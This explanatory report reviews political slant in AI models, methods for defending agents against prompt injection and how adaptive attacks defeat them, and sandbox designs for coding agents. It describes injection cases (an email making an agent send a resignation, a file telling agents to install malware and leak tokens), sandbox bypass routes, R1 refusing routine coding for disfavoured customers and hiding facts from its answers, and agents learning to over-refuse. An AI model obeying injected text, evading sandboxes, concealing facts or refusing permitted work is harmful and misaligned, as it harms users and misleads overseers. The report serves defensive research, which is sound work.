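Companies, like governments, may impose a slant on a model. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives the example of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which answered that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Uren suggests that such answers cast doubt on Grok's output about Musk's interests.

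None of these studies applies a measure like the CCP alignment score to Russian or American official claims. The American models' low scores in CAISI's test show that they seldom repeat Beijing's talking points, but the test did not measure how often they repeat the US government's.

### Where the slant comes from

Chinese law gives developers a strong reason to control political answers. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. Before launch, according to CEIAS, a provider must submit a set of 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse or answer within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and it may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. A model can pass by either refusing or giving the official line, which may be why Chinese models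 differ so much in how often they do each.

ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study released before the rules took effect, and it refused far less often than the other three. This is consistent with the rules causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the difference, and one model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the difference.

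Training data can slant a model without anyone intending it. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

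The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, on additional scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but the model trained on 64,000 articles answered that China was a democracy. Training on other Chinese news or ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but to a lesser extent.

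State media can make up much more of the data in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembles 118 million state media articles, reports a share of up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

Later tuning, in which a developer trains a model on examples of good and bad answers, leaves different traces. CEIAS describes a 2025 paper by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara in which DeepSeek's written reasoning contained sensitive facts that its final answers omitted or altered. Gaps in the training data can't explain this, since the model had just produced the facts. China Media Project also found that Qwen3 generated instructions to itself to avoid negative statements in answers about China, but to be neutral and objective about the United States, Kenya or Belgium.

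Chinese benchmarks may add to the pressure on models to repeat official narratives. One of them, CMMLU, includes a section on "security study" alongside history and traffic rules, according to China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025). Developers who tune a model to score well on CMMLU may also push it towards official answers.

The last possible cause is a filter on the hosted service, which can block or replace an answer after the model has generated it. This is easy to check with open-weight models, because a downloaded model runs without the provider's filter, so any remaining slant must be in the weights. CAISI and the security company CrowdStrike both ran downloaded DeepSeek models and still found censorship. Liu and colleagues also found that open-weight models refused requests more often when they concerned China. An agent built on such a model will have the same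 tendencies wherever it runs.

Running the weights can't show whether a slant comes from training data or later tuning, because both change the same weights. Comparing languages helps a little. In the Llama experiment, the effect of Chinese news was strongest in Chinese and in languages with similar writing. If training data explained the whole slant, Chinese models should therefore behave much more like other models when asked in English. Pan and Xu found that switching to English reduced refusals, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Training data probably explains most of the slant in American models, which no Chinese regulator approves, and only part of it in Chinese ones.

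### How this differs from hijacking

A slant learned in training affects a model's answers to ordinary questions from any user, whereas hijacking ends when the attacker's text is gone. A filter that searches emails and web pages for injected instructions won't catch the slant, because there are none, and a sandbox doesn't correct what an agent writes.

A model can also resist hijacking relatively well and still be heavily censored. R1-0528 was the hardest to hijack of the DeepSeek models CAISI tested, but by December CAISI was calling it the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

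An agent that repeats claims from a state media article in its search results is a less clear-cut case. The slant comes from outside text, as in an injection, but the article contains no instructions for the agent, which is summarising what it found, as the user asked. The remedy is to give the agent better sources rather than to make it resist commands.

### Does the slant affect an agent's work?

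When an agent researches or drafts, a slanted answer becomes a slanted briefing. CEIAS warns against using the models it tested for foreign policy analysis, and its results justify the warning at least for Kimi and DeepSeek as OpenRouter served them. Refusals can also interrupt ordinary jobs such as drafting a leaflet or translating a speech.

Whether politics affects technical work is much less certain. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek gave highly biased accounts of events such as the SARS outbreak of 2002 and China's early handling of COVID-19. It suggests that a similar model might distort statistics when analysing health data, but this is conjecture because the experiments did not test it.

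The best-known claim about technical work comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), which describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. CrowdStrike ran each task five times in each of 121 configurations, which included a plain version and versions with irrelevant details about the customer, such as "run by Uyghurs" or "based in Taiwan". A language model graded the security of the code. Without added details, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the instructions described an industrial control system based in Tibet.

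CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline and amounts to about eight more vulnerable responses in every 100. Uren suspects the company picked an especially bad case, because it published a rate for this very specific scenario but not for Tibet, Taiwan or Hong Kong in general.

The number of configurations strengthens his suspicion. With 120 configurations and 250 responses for each, the highest rate would typically reach about 25% by chance, even if the details had no effect and the responses were independent. That is not far below 27.2%. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. That would be better evidence, but the post doesn't include overall rates for those groups.

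Grading errors are a smaller concern. The model that graded the code agreed with a human on about 91% of 85 sampled responses, and errors that were equally common in all configurations would hide a real difference between them rather than create a false one.

One group tried and failed to reproduce the result, but this weakens the claim only slightly. *gersonkroiz's Shortform* reports testing two of the triggers and a neutral version on 20 tasks, five times each, and finding no noticeable difference in security. Simpler yes-or-no grading didn't change this. The group had no security background and found that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its design, and gersonkroiz accepts that the group's own approach may be to blame. The test was also small. With 100 responses per version, a real rise from 19% to 27% would fail to reach statistical significance about seven times in ten.

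*SecDrift* (2026) tested whether naming the customer's industry changes how secure the code is, and found no significant effect across several models. So CrowdStrike's effect, if it is real, probably comes from the words' political associations rather than from irrelevant detail in general. But *SecDrift* didn't test political terms, and its results for DeepSeek R1 are unreliable because that model returned code for only 43% of the prompts.

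Even if the effect is real, it need not be deliberate. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. R1 would have learned to associate certain names with hostility, which then affected its code. Nobody has tested this explanation on R1. It also conflicts with the view of the Republican congressman Darin LaHood, who, according to Uren, took the research as proof that the CCP "will use any tool at its disposal" against American security. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents based on early press reports, classes the finding as harm that had already occurred, although the insecure code came from an experiment.

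CrowdStrike's result on refusals is much harder to attribute to chance. When the instructions mentioned Falun Gong, R1 refused to write the code 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1 produced a full plan for the program in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then refused the request in its final output. An agent built on R1 could therefore stop partway through a routine programming job because of who the customer was.

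## Can training or filtering stop a model from following injected instructions?

Training and filtering can make hijacking much rarer, but nobody has shown that they can stop a determined attacker. The four main methods are training a model to give less weight to less trusted sources, training it on examples of attacks, marking outside text so the model can recognise it, and running classifiers that look for injected instructions or suspicious actions. OpenAI and Anthropic both combine several of these.

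### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy" in April 2024, in which a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and both outrank anything in a web page or tool result. The model learns to judge whether an instruction fits the goals of those who outrank its author. If a user asks for help with a recipe on a web page, an instruction to preheat the oven fits the request, but one to email the user's contacts does not. Willison (2024) noted that the researchers did not want models to reject every instruction in outside text, because many are harmless.

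In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain why it is hard to train a model to resist injected instructions. A model can fail a test because it can't follow a complicated instruction, even if it correctly ranked the sources of its instructions. It can also learn to refuse too much, which looks safe. They trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks meant to avoid these problems while software generated new attacks. Its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, cutting failures by almost two thirds, with little loss of ability. It also scored near the maximum on OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, but that test used fixed attacks.

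Training of this kind can leave large gaps. OpenAI trained an earlier model, the small open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, to follow an instruction hierarchy. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks still hijacked it in 47% of AgentDojo runs.

Ranking sources also can't settle every case. A user may tell a coding agent to follow the set-up instructions in a project file, so the agent has the user's permission to act on outside text. The model then has to judge which steps the user would want, and a malicious step may look much like the others.

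### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers show a model inputs that contain attacks and reward it for continuing with the user's task. SecAlign does this with pairs of responses. Its developers insert an instruction, made from a template or designed by hand, into the data for an ordinary request, then pair a response that answers the user with one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first response more likely relative to the second.

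Models trained this way don't always complete fewer ordinary tasks. A study by He and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with Meta-SecAlign, a later version of the method, completed 29.9% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 40.2% for the original model. But Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that a 70-billion-parameter version completed 73.2%, compared with 56.7% for the model it was based on.

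Part of the loss may come from how developers score the agent during training. A common reward is:

reward = U × (1 − A)

U is 1 if the agent completes the user's task, and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task. An agent scores zero if it ignores the injection but gives up on the user's task, or if the attacker hijacks it. The score doesn't distinguish between these two failures, and the model may learn to stop whenever outside text looks suspicious.

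Developers can also automate the search for attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model can test a draft attack in a simulator, read a record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and revise the attack. In one attack it found, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that still work. Outside attackers can't see the agent's full reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage, but its search can still miss attacks that they find.

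### Marking outside text

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching don't require retraining the model. Spotlighting puts markers around tool results to show the model that they are data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool results so that the model reads the request last.

He et al. tested spotlighting and sandwiching on Qwen3-4B. Fixed attacks succeeded on average 33.3% of the time without a defence, 29.1% with spotlighting and 17.1% with sandwiching. The agent completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 57.7% with spotlighting and 60.8% with sandwiching.

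Spotlighting made almost no difference against attacks that imitated chat formatting (45.7% with spotlighting, 46.2% without). This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge the source of a text partly by its style.

### Classifiers

A content classifier is a separate, usually small model that reads each tool result and flags suspected injections. If it removes the whole flagged item, the agent also loses any information it needed from that item. With a classifier called PromptGuard, one type of attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded 0.24% of the time, but the agent completed the user's task in only 16.2% of the attacked runs, compared with 31.9% without a defence.

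Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem because most outside text is harmless. Suppose one email in 1,000 contains an injection, and a classifier catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of other emails. In 100,000 emails, the classifier will catch 95 attacks and raise 999 false alarms. An agent that reads 20 harmless items during a task has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

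Other defences screen the agent's actions. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the outside text. In He and colleagues' tests, MELON made tasks take two to three and a half times as long and reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 61.9% to 54.6%. It can also block legitimate calls, since an agent often needs outside text to decide what to do next.

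### When the attacker adapts

Most of these results come from fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences using attacks adapted to each defence. For most of the defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, such as 2% on AgentDojo for Meta-SecAlign.

For the AgentDojo tests, a language model wrote an injection, saw how the agent responded, received a score from another model and tried again, up to 800 times per scenario. The table gives the share of 80 scenarios in which at least one try succeeded. The ordinary tasks are from the full benchmark.

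| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google's classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
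| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without one. PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. This drop may depend on the model or the set-up, because He and colleagues found no such drop using PIGuard with Qwen3-4B.

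The remaining five defences also failed. The adaptive attack hijacked the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model in 96% of scenarios. It succeeded in every case against StruQ, a related training method, and against Data Sentinel, which tests whether outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, both of which are meant to prevent jailbreaks.

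Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 participants together beat every challenge. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and software attacked, at least one person succeeded, while the software succeeded in 69% of them.

These rates measure how often an attacker with hundreds of tries and detailed feedback eventually succeeds. In the classifier tests, the attacking software also received the classifier's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. A defence that fails under these conditions may still slow attackers down. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 tries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. In the one contest scenario that tested MELON, the success rate per submission fell from 11.1% to 0.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, but rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%, against GPT-5 with little reasoning.

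### A larger pile of attacks

He et al. (University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH) tested whether training a model on more attacks helps it resist unfamiliar ones. They ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer hijacked it in 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282.

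The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train one copy of the model on each collection. They tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 AgentDojo tasks. The most successful hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the other copy in 27.5%. Those rates amount to 19 and 11 tasks, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out. The tasks were also unusually hard, because the researchers chose ones in which simple attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

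The larger collection also gave worse results in two of three further comparisons, but only by one or two tasks. Both comparisons used Llama 3.1 8B, for which the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks), so they add little evidence that size does harm. In the third, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy correct actions, and the larger collection gave a slightly better result. Even the gap between 19 and 11 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two results are treated as independent samples. The experiment shows that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer model, but it doesn't establish that a larger collection makes a model less safe.

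He and colleagues think the attacks were too similar. An attack tool is rewarded for succeeding, so once it finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could raise its variety score by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on a thousand rewordings of the claim that the user's task is already finished may learn to resist that claim but still obey an instruction disguised as a to-do list item.

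To test this explanation, the researchers had language models identify the trick in each attack and rate, from 0 to 1, how well the tricks collected so far explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the rating for RL-Hammer's tricks levelled off early at about 0.2, and the rating for PISmith's stopped improving or declined. Nobody has checked these ratings against human judgement.

### PIPETTE

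He and colleagues' own system, PIPETTE, gives its attack tool an extra reward for new tricks:

extra reward = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the attack works, and E rates how fully already known tricks explain it. A variation on a known trick has an E close to 1, so it earns almost nothing. The resulting collection scored about 0.6 on the unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on it with the same reinforcement learning method as before, the worst hijacking rate fell to 20%. This fits the explanation about variety, but PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks. Comparing collections of equal size with different numbers of tricks would separate the effects of variety and size.

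PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains. The agent learns to check whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. To show the model where it went wrong, PIPETTE scores each token the agent generates:

token score = log(probability if told to ignore the injection ÷ probability if told to obey it)

Suppose a model gives the address in an outgoing email a probability of 2% when told to ignore the injection and 60% when told to obey it. The score is about −3.4, so training makes that address less likely. A token needed for the user's task should get a higher score, so training is less likely to make the model abandon the task.

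Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against three of the four models the researchers trained, and 2.2% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B. They also tried two adaptive attacks on three of the models, with up to about 250 tries on each of the 40 hard tasks. The stronger of the two gave these results:

| Model | No added defence | Earlier training method | PIPETTE |
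|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70% | 30% (SecOPD) | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | – | 10% |

PIPETTE had little effect on how often the four models completed ordinary tasks, with changes ranging from a drop of about one percentage point to a gain of three. Under the stronger adaptive attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task 90% of the time, down from 97.5%.

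These are good results, but the attackers were fairly weak. The model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters and wasn't told how to get around PIPETTE. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro and allowed more than three times as many tries. Their attack hijacked a large Meta-SecAlign model in 96% of scenarios, while the attack by He and colleagues hijacked a small one in 12.5%. The models and tasks differ, but the size of the gap suggests that a stronger attacker might also do much better against PIPETTE. The sample is also small, and four successes in 40 tasks are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%.

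### Is a complete fix impossible?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in its post about Atlas that prompt injection, much like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C reached a similar conclusion that month in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He argued that detecting injections, marking data and training models to prioritise instructions all try to separate instructions from data in a technology that doesn't distinguish between them.

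David C's argument explains why a guarantee is hard to give, but it isn't a proof. A model can learn distinctions that nobody built into it, and training made GPT-5-Mini better at ranking sources. Experiments are needed to find out how reliable such a learned distinction can become.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, and the analogy has some basis in practice. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing something harmful. A classifier trained to spot crude commands will have trouble with a plausible request. But the analogy doesn't show that models must remain as easy to fool as people. The Decoder objects that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can fix its model.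 This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't show that a fix exists.

Nasr and colleagues provide the strongest evidence. They broke all 12 defences, and they note that defences for image classifiers have a similar history of failure. This doesn't prove that every future defence will fail. Nasr and colleagues also note that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust when developers generated new attacks throughout training, although only against the kinds of attack used. OpenAI now does something similar for Atlas, but PIPETTE still collects all its attacks from the original model before training begins.

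Measured attack success rates have fallen recently. In Anthropic's browser tests, for example, the rate dropped by almost 90% between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A drop that large suggests that developers can still improve resistance a great deal, though the tests don't measure how well a better attacker would do. The evidence as a whole supports planning for some successful attacks, without assuming that today's rates are the best anyone can achieve.

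### Planning for the attacks that succeed

Lowering the attack success rate makes incidents rarer but doesn't limit how much damage one can do. If an organisation's agents read 1,000 hostile emails a year and 0.2% of those emails hijack an agent, the organisation should expect about two hijackings a year. Cutting the rate to 0.02% would reduce that to about one every five years, but if the agent can transfer the company's money, a single hijacking could still empty the account.

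The average also assumes the attacks are unrelated, but an attacker can reuse a working message on every employee's agent. The system's designers therefore need to consider what happens if many agents fail together.

David C recommends ordinary software limits on what an agent can do, because these work even when the model obeys the attacker. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for the task. He also advises logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, successful searches for an attack took a median of 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and defence. A company may therefore have time to notice an attacker who practises on its live system, but it won't see attempts made on a private copy of the same agent.

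## What does a sandbox do, and which attacks does it stop?

A sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't make the model any less likely to follow an injected instruction. An organisation that expects two hijackings a year should still expect two after sandboxing its agents, though the hijacked agents may no longer be able to reach anything beyond the files for the job they were doing.

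Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic argues that training and filters have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as companies give agents more access. A sandbox reduces the possible damage, because the operating system or other software outside the model enforces its limits. If a program has no network connection, it can't send a file to an attacker, even if the model follows the attacker's instructions.

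A sandbox therefore stops attacks that need something outside it, such as a saved password, a system file or the attacker's server. It doesn't stop attacks that use only the access an agent needs for its job. The assistant in the earlier example needed access to change the mailbox, so isolating the computer it ran on wouldn't have stopped it from marking the deadline email as read.

### The parts of a sandbox

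File limits determine which folders an agent's commands can read and change. A coding agent usually gets a workspace, the folder containing the project it is working on. Reading is often restricted much less than writing. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the workspace, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. But they can read almost the whole computer, including files containing saved credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to log in to services). Some files inside the workspace also need protection, because other programs run them automatically or take settings from them. Claude Code blocks changes to its own settings files there, since a command could otherwise edit them to give itself more permissions.

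Network limits determine which addresses those commands can contact. The simplest limit is to turn the network off. The alternative is to keep a list of allowed addresses. A proxy, which is a program outside the sandbox, checks each connection request against the list. On Linux, Claude Code gives sandboxed commands no other route to the network, so a malicious program can't get around the list by ignoring the proxy. OpenAI applies a similar policy when its own staff use its coding agent, Codex, allowing expected destinations, blocking some others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

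Process limits have to apply to the programs an agent starts and to any programs those start in turn. Otherwise, a malicious program could escape the restrictions by launching another one. The sandbox also has to stop commands run inside it from directing applications outside it. On macOS, for example, Claude Code's sandbox blocks the messages that one application uses to control another.

Credentials are safest if they never enter the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how this works when Claude Code runs on the company's servers. The agent often needs to send code to GitHub, a site where developers store and share it. The sandbox contains only a limited credential, which works with Anthropic's proxy and nowhere else. The proxy checks what the agent is sending and where, then adds the user's real GitHub token and passes the request on. A hijacked agent could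 still send bad code wherever it has permission to write, but it couldn't steal the token.

Claude Code has a similar option for users' own computers. Commands in the sandbox get a placeholder instead of the real key, so an attacker who copied the placeholder would have nothing of value. The proxy substitutes the real key only in requests to approved addresses.

Finally, a sandbox can be disposable. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* describes a cloud sandbox that the company creates for each session of its coding agent and deletes at the end, along with any malware in it. Other cloud sandboxes last longer. The one in Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* keeps its files between turns of a conversation. According to Google's *Environments in managed agents*, developers can also reuse an earlier sandbox with all its files and packages. Reusing a sandbox saves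 setup time but also preserves anything an attacker left in it.

### Operating-system restrictions, containers and virtual machines

Developers build these limits in three main ways, which differ in how much the agent's programs share with the host, the computer running the sandbox. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file, use the network or start another program.

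With operating-system restrictions, the agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the host, and the kernel refuses requests that break the sandbox's rules. Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt for this on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox starts quickly, and the agent can use the tools already on the computer. But the commands share the host's kernel and file system, so a rule that is too permissive exposes the user's real files, and a flaw in the kernel could expose the whole machine.

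A container gives programs their own file system and their own list of running processes. They see only the host folders that someone has made available inside the container. But an ordinary container still uses the host's kernel, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw could reach the host and any other containers on it. gVisor reduces this risk by handling the container's requests in a separate kernel that runs as a program. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor before reaching the host's kernel. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* calls this the strongest isolation available for that coding agent.

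A virtual machine simulates a separate computer with its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor allocates the host's hardware and keeps the virtual machine isolated from the host. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine's kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, or in a connection to the host, to get further. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, uses a virtual machine with six main isolation mechanisms. Anthropic says that two of them would still work if the agent gained full control inside the virtual machine, because they operate outside the virtual machine's kernel.

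| Method | Shared with the host | What a flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Kernel and file system | The user's files or the whole host |
| Ordinary container | Kernel and mounted folders | The host and other containers on it |
| Container with gVisor | Mounted folders, and the host's kernel only through gVisor | gVisor itself, then the host if the attacker finds another flaw |
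| Virtual machine | Hardware, through the hypervisor, and mounted folders | The host, if the flaw is in the hypervisor or a connection to the host |

A stronger boundary helps most against programs that attack the boundary itself, but an injected instruction can often cause harm without doing so. If a user mounts a folder of saved keys in a virtual machine and leaves the network open, a malicious program can read the keys and send them out without attacking the hypervisor. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* similarly warns that if a user runs Codex in a container with Codex's own sandbox turned off, a malicious project could send out anything available in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

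Anthropic's experience also suggests that the type of boundary is rarely the weak point. The company reports that gVisor and the hypervisor have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it wrote itself. For most injected instructions, what people put inside the sandbox and what they let it contact probably matter more than whether it is a container or a virtual machine.

### What current products do by default

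The table compares three coding agents that run on the user's computer, based on their developers' documentation from June to October 2026. For Gemini CLI, the file and network limits are those of the default macOS profile.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off until the user enables it | On | Off until the user enables it |
| Where commands can write | Workspace, temporary folder and added folders | Workspace, including temporary folders | Project folder |
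| What they can read | Almost the whole computer | The user can block chosen paths | Most files |
| Network access | No addresses allowed at first, asks about new ones | Off, asks before turning it on | Open |

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands (those the agent runs on the command line) and the programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's actual desktop, and the only barrier is a permission prompt for each application.

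Users can also loosen the sandbox or lose it without meaning to. If software the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to quit instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside, though a setting can turn this off. In the mode that skips permission prompts, commands can contact addresses that aren't on the allowed list unless the user or an administrator has locked the list.

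Codex has more protection by default, but a single setting removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI advises against using this setting, which has "dangerously" in its name. Injected instructions can still reach Codex when the network is off, because it can search the web through an index of pages that OpenAI maintains. OpenAI says using the index reduces exposure to hostile live pages but warns users not to trust the results.

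The cloud version of Codex runs in containers on OpenAI's servers. A setup script first downloads the software the project needs, using the network and any secrets the user has supplied. OpenAI then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts, so the agent has neither when it reads anything an attacker may have written.

Gemini CLI's default macOS sandbox profile restricts writing but leaves the network open, so a hijacked agent can read a user's files and send them to an attacker. Gemini CLI offers five other macOS profiles, including one that restricts reading and sends all network traffic through a proxy. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, the company stopped serving Gemini CLI to consumer accounts on June 18, 2026 and directed those users to its Antigravity products. When the blogger DeepakNess quoted Google's documentation,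 Antigravity's sandbox was also off by default and worked only on macOS.

Other developers have chosen different defaults. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned sandboxing on for all users with version 1.14, although sandboxed commands can still read most of the file system.

Some products keep the agent's code further from the user's computer. Google's coding agent Jules runs each task in a new virtual machine in the cloud, so a hijacked agent couldn't damage the user's computer. But that machine has internet access, so the agent could send away the code it was working on. Claude Cowork instead runs on the user's computer, in the virtual machine described above. Anthropic thought office workers shouldn't have to judge whether a command is safe, so this boundary is always on. The code that Cowork runs can reach only a folder the user has selected and Claude's own settings folder,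 and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

Browser agents need a different kind of isolation, because most of what an attacker wants from them is on websites where the user is already logged in. According to Google Cloud, Google limits each task for Chrome's agent to the sites it needs. CyberInsider reports that each task has one list of sites the agent can only read and another of sites it can also act on. If the user asks the agent to buy shoes, text in a product review shouldn't be able to make it open the user's bank account, because the bank's site wouldn't be on either list. Google also has a separate model check the agent's actions against the user's goal, which is closer to a permission control than to a sandbox.

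Sandboxing can also reduce how often an agent interrupts its user. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code, but doesn't explain how it made the comparison. The figure measures convenience, not security. Fewer prompts could lead people to read the remaining ones more carefully, but also mean that nobody reviews most of what the agent does inside the sandbox.

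### One attack, four set-ups

Suppose a project's notes contain an instruction to download and run a program from an untrusted address, as in one of CAISI's tests, and a coding agent follows it. The attacker wrote the program to read the keys saved in the user's home folder, outside the workspace, and send them to a server.

With no sandbox, every step works because the program has the same access as the user. It can read the keys and send them away, install other malware that runs again after a restart, or use the keys to log in to other machines.

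Suppose next that the sandbox limits only file access, so commands can't read or write the user's files outside the workspace. The agent can still download and run the program. The program can't open the saved keys, but it can send the attacker the whole project, including any passwords developers have left in the code. Programs also often receive keys through environment variables, which are settings passed to them when they start, and file limits don't hide these. If the sandbox limits only writing, as Gemini CLI's default profile does, the program can read the saved keys and send them to the attacker, so the original attack succeeds.

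If the sandbox limits only the network and blocks all connections, the download fails and the attack stops. But the attacker could instead put the program in the project itself, so the agent wouldn't need to download it. That program could read the keys but not send them directly. With no file limits, it could also change a file that the user's other software later runs outside the sandbox. The attacker's code would then have the user's normal network access and could send the keys. Anthropic gives the same reason for requiring both kinds of limit.

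With both limits in place, the download fails, and a program already in the project can't read the keys or contact the attacker. It also can't change anything outside the workspace to get around those limits. It can still delete or sabotage the project's code, and sabotaged code could do further harm if the user later runs it without a sandbox.

| Limits | Can the agent download the program? | Can the program read the saved keys? | Can it send them away? | What else can the attacker do? |
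|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Anything the user can do |
| Files only | Yes | No | No | Steal the project and any keys in environment variables |
| Network only | No | Yes, if it is already in the project | Not directly | Change files that will later run outside the sandbox |
| Both | No | No | No | Damage the project |

Actual products don't match these rows exactly. Claude Code's sandbox leaves the saved keys readable by default, so only the network limit keeps an attacker from getting them, and each address the user approves could weaken that protection. The user can block access to credential files but has to list them, because Claude Code has no built-in list.

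The security company Forever Security says it found a real attack of this kind. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, a file on a customer's computer contained instructions for AI agents to install a malicious software package and send out the tokens that kept the user logged in. The researchers reproduced the attack with both Codex and Claude Code, but TechRadar doesn't mention whether the sandboxes were on. Under Codex's default settings, a command that downloads a package needs the user's approval, so the attack should have required either a looser setting or a user who carelessly approved the command.

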